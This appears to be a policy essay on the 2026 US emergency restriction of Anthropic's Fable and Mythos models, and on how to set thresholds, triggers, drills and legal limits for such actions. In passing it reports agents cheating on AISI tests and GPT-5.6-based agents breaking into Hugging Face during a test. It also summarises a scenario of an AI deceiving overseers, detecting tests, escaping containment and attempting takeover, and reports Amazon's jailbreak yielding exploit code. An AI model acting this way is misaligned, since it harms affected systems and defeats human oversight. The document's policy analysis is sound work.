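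- June 12: Officials called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.
- June 26: Lutnick let more than 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for about 20 partners only, because the government had asked it to.
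- June 30: The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable returned the next day.
- July 9: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, a day after the government approved it.

Anthropic's detailed public warning in April led, after eight weeks, to an order that any developer could ignore, while Jassy's call about a single bypass led to a ban in about a day. One reason for the difference is that Fable was already publicly available, so officials could see the risk of waiting. Jassy had also reached a cabinet member who had been worried about Mythos for weeks.

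### What the officials knew

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. A White House official told Politico that officials consulted the NSA about these findings and felt they had "proof" (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*).

Officials had also heard more alarming claims about the underlying model. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the NSA's director had said Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that this was a test the NSA reportedly ran on its own networks. Shashank Joshi, the Economist journalist whose article spread the quotation, later said readers shouldn't take it literally because the result surely depended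 on other tools and particular conditions.

The seriousness of Amazon's discovery is still disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed the report, said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but officials could have checked it in an afternoon by trying Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5. The better argument for the government is that Fable is far more capable at hacking than GPT-5.5, so even a small gap in its safeguards deserved attention.

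People also disagree about whether Anthropic cooperated. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem, and White House officials called the controls a last resort after hours of requests. A source at Anthropic said the government had given no details of the threat when it set the deadline. Both accounts could be true if officials wanted the model taken down immediately and Amodei wanted to see the evidence first.

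CAISI's part is the hardest to establish. Its tests before the ban seem to have had little influence, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic only on the following Monday, according to Transformer. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first fixes as not good enough. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts don't strictly conflict, because safeguards could be strong in general and still let one technique through. The halt on CAISI's reports means outsiders can't read what its testers concluded.

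Anthropic's eventual fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding work. In a thread quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable #6*, Alex Stamos of Corridor argued that such caution makes American models much less useful to defenders outside the trusted group and will push security startups towards Chinese models.

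CAISI did more in the GPT-5.6 case. It carried out the evaluation, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer the agency's questions, according to Quartz (2026). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named Lutnick, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials involved in the approval. During the preview, the government approved access customer by customer, The Next Web (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". It also wrote that the model had found bugs in two browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own.

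In the same month as the review, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests. The review could not have removed this danger, because officials had been deciding which customers could use the model and the harm came from OpenAI's own use of it.

### When an uncertain warning is worth acting on

Officials rarely know whether a warning is right, so they need a way to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Weather forecasters use a simple one called the cost-loss rule. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of a precaution, and e the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Taking the precaution costs C for certain and leaves an average loss of p(1 − e)L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when:

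p > C / (eL)

Suppose a model might enable a cyberattack that would do $20 billion of damage, and that $50 million of emergency patching would prevent half of that damage. The patching is worth its cost if the probability of an attack is above 0.5% ($50 million divided by $10 billion), so officials should pay for it even if they are 99% sure that no attack is coming.

Different precautions have different thresholds. All the figures below are invented, and they all assume a $20 billion loss.

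| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning to infrastructure operators | $1 million | 5% | 0.1% |
| Emergency patching | $50 million | 50% | 0.5% |
| Taking a popular model offline | $2 billion | 50% | 20% |
| Taking it offline when rival models can do the same thing | $2 billion | 5% | Never |

In the last case the formula gives 200%, and no probability can be that high. Much of the argument over Fable was about e. If Anthropic was right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, banning Fable prevented almost none of the harm from that technique. If officials were right that the bypass might open the way to Mythos's full abilities, a ban could have prevented a great deal of harm. The two sides argued about whether the bypass was "serious" without comparing what it made possible with what other models could already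 do, which someone could have tested.

### False alarms

If the probability of disaster is 0.5%, about 199 of every 200 warnings will not be followed by one. Acting on all 200 would cost $10 billion and prevent, on average, half of one $20 billion disaster, so the government would just break even. An agency that issued one such warning a month would have an even chance of going more than 11 years without a disaster. Some precautions may also prevent a disaster entirely, and the public would count those warnings as false alarms too.

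People stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. About 70% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and AI warnings at the 0.5% threshold would be wrong far more often. Each expensive response to a false alarm therefore also makes the next precaution less effective.

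The Air Force's nuclear detection network had 111 false alerts before the one that revealed the Soviet bomb. An alert led only to more flights and more laboratory tests, so a false one did little harm. An AI warning system could work the same way. A doubtful report would lead first to a repeat of the test, then to a private call to the people at risk, and to a public restriction only if the evidence held up. In June, officials went from a phone call to a worldwide restriction with few steps in between.

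Attaching a probability to each warning would also help. If an agency says there is one chance in 200 of an attack and no attack comes, it hasn't made a mistake. Over many warnings, outsiders can check whether events that the agency rated at 10% happened about a tenth of the time. They can't do this when officials only call something a "national security threat". They also can't do it for very rare events, because even decades of warnings would give too few cases.

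### Where the rule breaks down

The cost-loss rule works best for losses that a country can absorb and price. For an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, any figure for L is partly a moral judgment. If officials treat the loss as infinite, the threshold falls to zero, and even the weakest evidence justifies any precaution. The rule can then support opposite policies, because someone afraid of losing control of AI could argue for stopping American development and someone afraid of a Chinese lead could argue for speeding it up, both claiming to prevent an infinite loss.

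The probability is no easier to estimate. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 0.05% chance for an event that has never happened, yet the rule leads to opposite decisions for the two. The rule also leaves out the fact that the developer bears much of the cost of a ban while the public gets most of the protection, so the two will sincerely disagree about the same warning. Finally, it treats the choice as final, when officials can often learn more by waiting a day.

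For such losses, officials would do better to use the rule to check their reasoning than to calculate the answer. They can favor precautions that are easy to reverse and that help against several dangers, as in capability-based planning. They can limit how long an emergency measure lasts without new evidence. They should also write down their estimates of p and e before they act, so that others can see which assumption the decision depended on.

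### Triggers and the people who respond to them

A trigger is a measurement that officials agree in advance will start a particular response. In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose that US intelligence and testing agencies list warning indicators for AI and tie each one to a defined response, such as stricter export controls or more money for automated defenses. For example, the agencies could agree that if an openly released model finishes the simulated network The Last Ones in half its attempts, CISA must brief infrastructure operators within two days and shorten patching deadlines for federal agencies. Officials would then argue about costs before an emergency, when companies and politicians are under less pressure.

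Triggers based on test results can be unreliable. UK AISI has found agents cheating on its tests and a misconfigured router in one of its simulations, either of which could produce a false result. Tests also become too easy, and a developer that knows the trigger score can train its model to score just below it. It is therefore safer if a trigger automatically starts a check and a meeting, and a person decides whether to take more burdensome measures.

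In June, nobody had agreed on what kind of jailbreak should trigger action. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures. But Mowshowitz describes it as little more than asking Fable to fix some code, which would make it easy to use and easy to find, so it would score high on the last two. Companies and officials will therefore have to agree how to weigh the four scores, and governments will need to decide for themselves which total requires them to act.

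Somebody also has to be responsible for the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that in mid-June, influence over AI policy was passing from Sacks and another adviser to a wider group of officials. At least half a dozen offices joined the technical talks over Fable. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the government set up a unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers in an emergency. Rosen and Covino also propose a council of outside experts with clearances, which officials would convene when an incident passes a set level of severity. The Super Intelligence Force now brings the main officials together, but a committee of cabinet members is poorly suited to handling a call at ten on a Friday night. It would need a duty officer with the authority to take the first, minor steps alone.

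### A plan for loss of control

A 2024 loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues shows how many decisions a response plan has to cover. In the scenario, a company is using an AI to speed up its research. Tests show that the AI is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and that it can tell when it is being tested and find holes in the software that contains it. The safety team asks the company to slow down, but the company's leaders refuse. Staff come to rely on security measures that earlier versions of the AI designed and that nobody fully understands. Within a few days to a few months, the AI far surpasses the best human scientists, and it later tries to take over.

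Wasil and colleagues concede that their particular takeover scenario is quite unlikely. Its earlier part matters more for planning, because officials could still intervene then. Officials might learn of the danger from monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, tests of internal models, reports that companies must file, whistleblowers, or public discussion of AI. The US government has since lost the required company reports as a source, because President Trump in January 2025 canceled the Biden order that mandated them.

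In the first 48 hours after detection, the government would halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. Wasil and colleagues speculate that over the following weeks to years, the government might nationalize the most dangerous research and seek a treaty with China.

Halting development is the hardest part, and the scenario doesn't name the official who would order it or the law that would allow it. The June letter to Anthropic wouldn't have been enough. It restricted access by foreign nationals, so a company could have kept training a dangerous system with its American staff. A usable plan would include a draft order already reviewed by government lawyers, a contact at each developer who can stop a training run, and instructions for preserving the logs. It would also list what the company must show before it can restart.

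The plan would also need a trigger. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far short of tenfold, but no published US rule specifies how fast progress must be before officials should step in, or what they should do first.

### What drills have exposed

The US government has practiced for AI incidents, though for a narrower problem. In June 2024, CISA ran the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, with more than 50 experts taking part. A second exercise that September simulated an attack on an AI system at a financial company. CISA used both to write its January 2025 playbook on sharing information about AI threats, so they presumably exposed the lack of an agreed way for companies and agencies to tell each other about an attack. CISA's public accounts describe the participants and aims but don't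 list which steps failed.

Neither exercise covered taking a model off the market, and officials had no agreed procedure when they did so in June 2026. They struggled to reach Amodei, who by one account close to Anthropic took an hour and a quarter to come to the phone. They imposed a restriction by nationality that the company had no way to apply. They also cut off allies, including UK AISI, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. An afternoon's drill with the same companies could have revealed each of these problems.

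Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises with government, companies and nonprofits, and a formal review after each real incident. Organizers should include a false alarm in the exercises so that officials practice withdrawing a restriction and explaining why, a process that took almost three weeks in June.

### Emergency powers and disfavored companies

A government with the power to pull a dangerous model off the market can also use that power to ruin the developer. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company sought contract terms barring their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that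 Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic or was just extreme caution about national security.

The government's defenders have several replies. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached Mythos's level. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it.

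The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence than any of these statements. OpenAI was on much friendlier terms with the White House than Anthropic was, yet officials still held back its model two weeks later. But they made a request to OpenAI before a launch, while they gave Anthropic a legal order that threatened criminal penalties. The difference may only reflect that Fable was already on sale and Anthropic had declined to withdraw it. The public evidence can't establish the officials' motives, so the safeguards need to work whatever those motives are.

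A government that restricts a model could start by publishing its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department could describe the threat, what the company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to have the same weakness. Officials should also have to run the same test on rival models before restricting one company. In a real emergency, they could impose the restriction first and run the test within a few days. Under this rule, if GPT-5.5 had behaved as Fable did, officials would have had to restrict both models or neither.

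Choosing who keeps access creates another opportunity for favoritism. Nairametrics' *US lifts Anthropic ban, allows Mythos 5 access* (2026) quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, on the organizations that got Mythos 5 back: "No one knows how these companies are picked." Altman also objected to the government "picking the customers". If the government published its criteria, such as running a power grid or a hospital network, a rejected company could challenge the decision.

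Although some critics reasonably fear giving any administration such a power in law, the government has already used it without a law written for it. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies for years that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

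Anthropic wants any such power to follow a fair and transparent process set out in law. Congress could let officials issue an order within hours but have it expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge with access to the classified evidence extends it. That would protect a disfavored company better than the present arrangement does. It would also protect the public, since a court is less likely to strike down an order during a real emergency if Congress has clearly authorized it.
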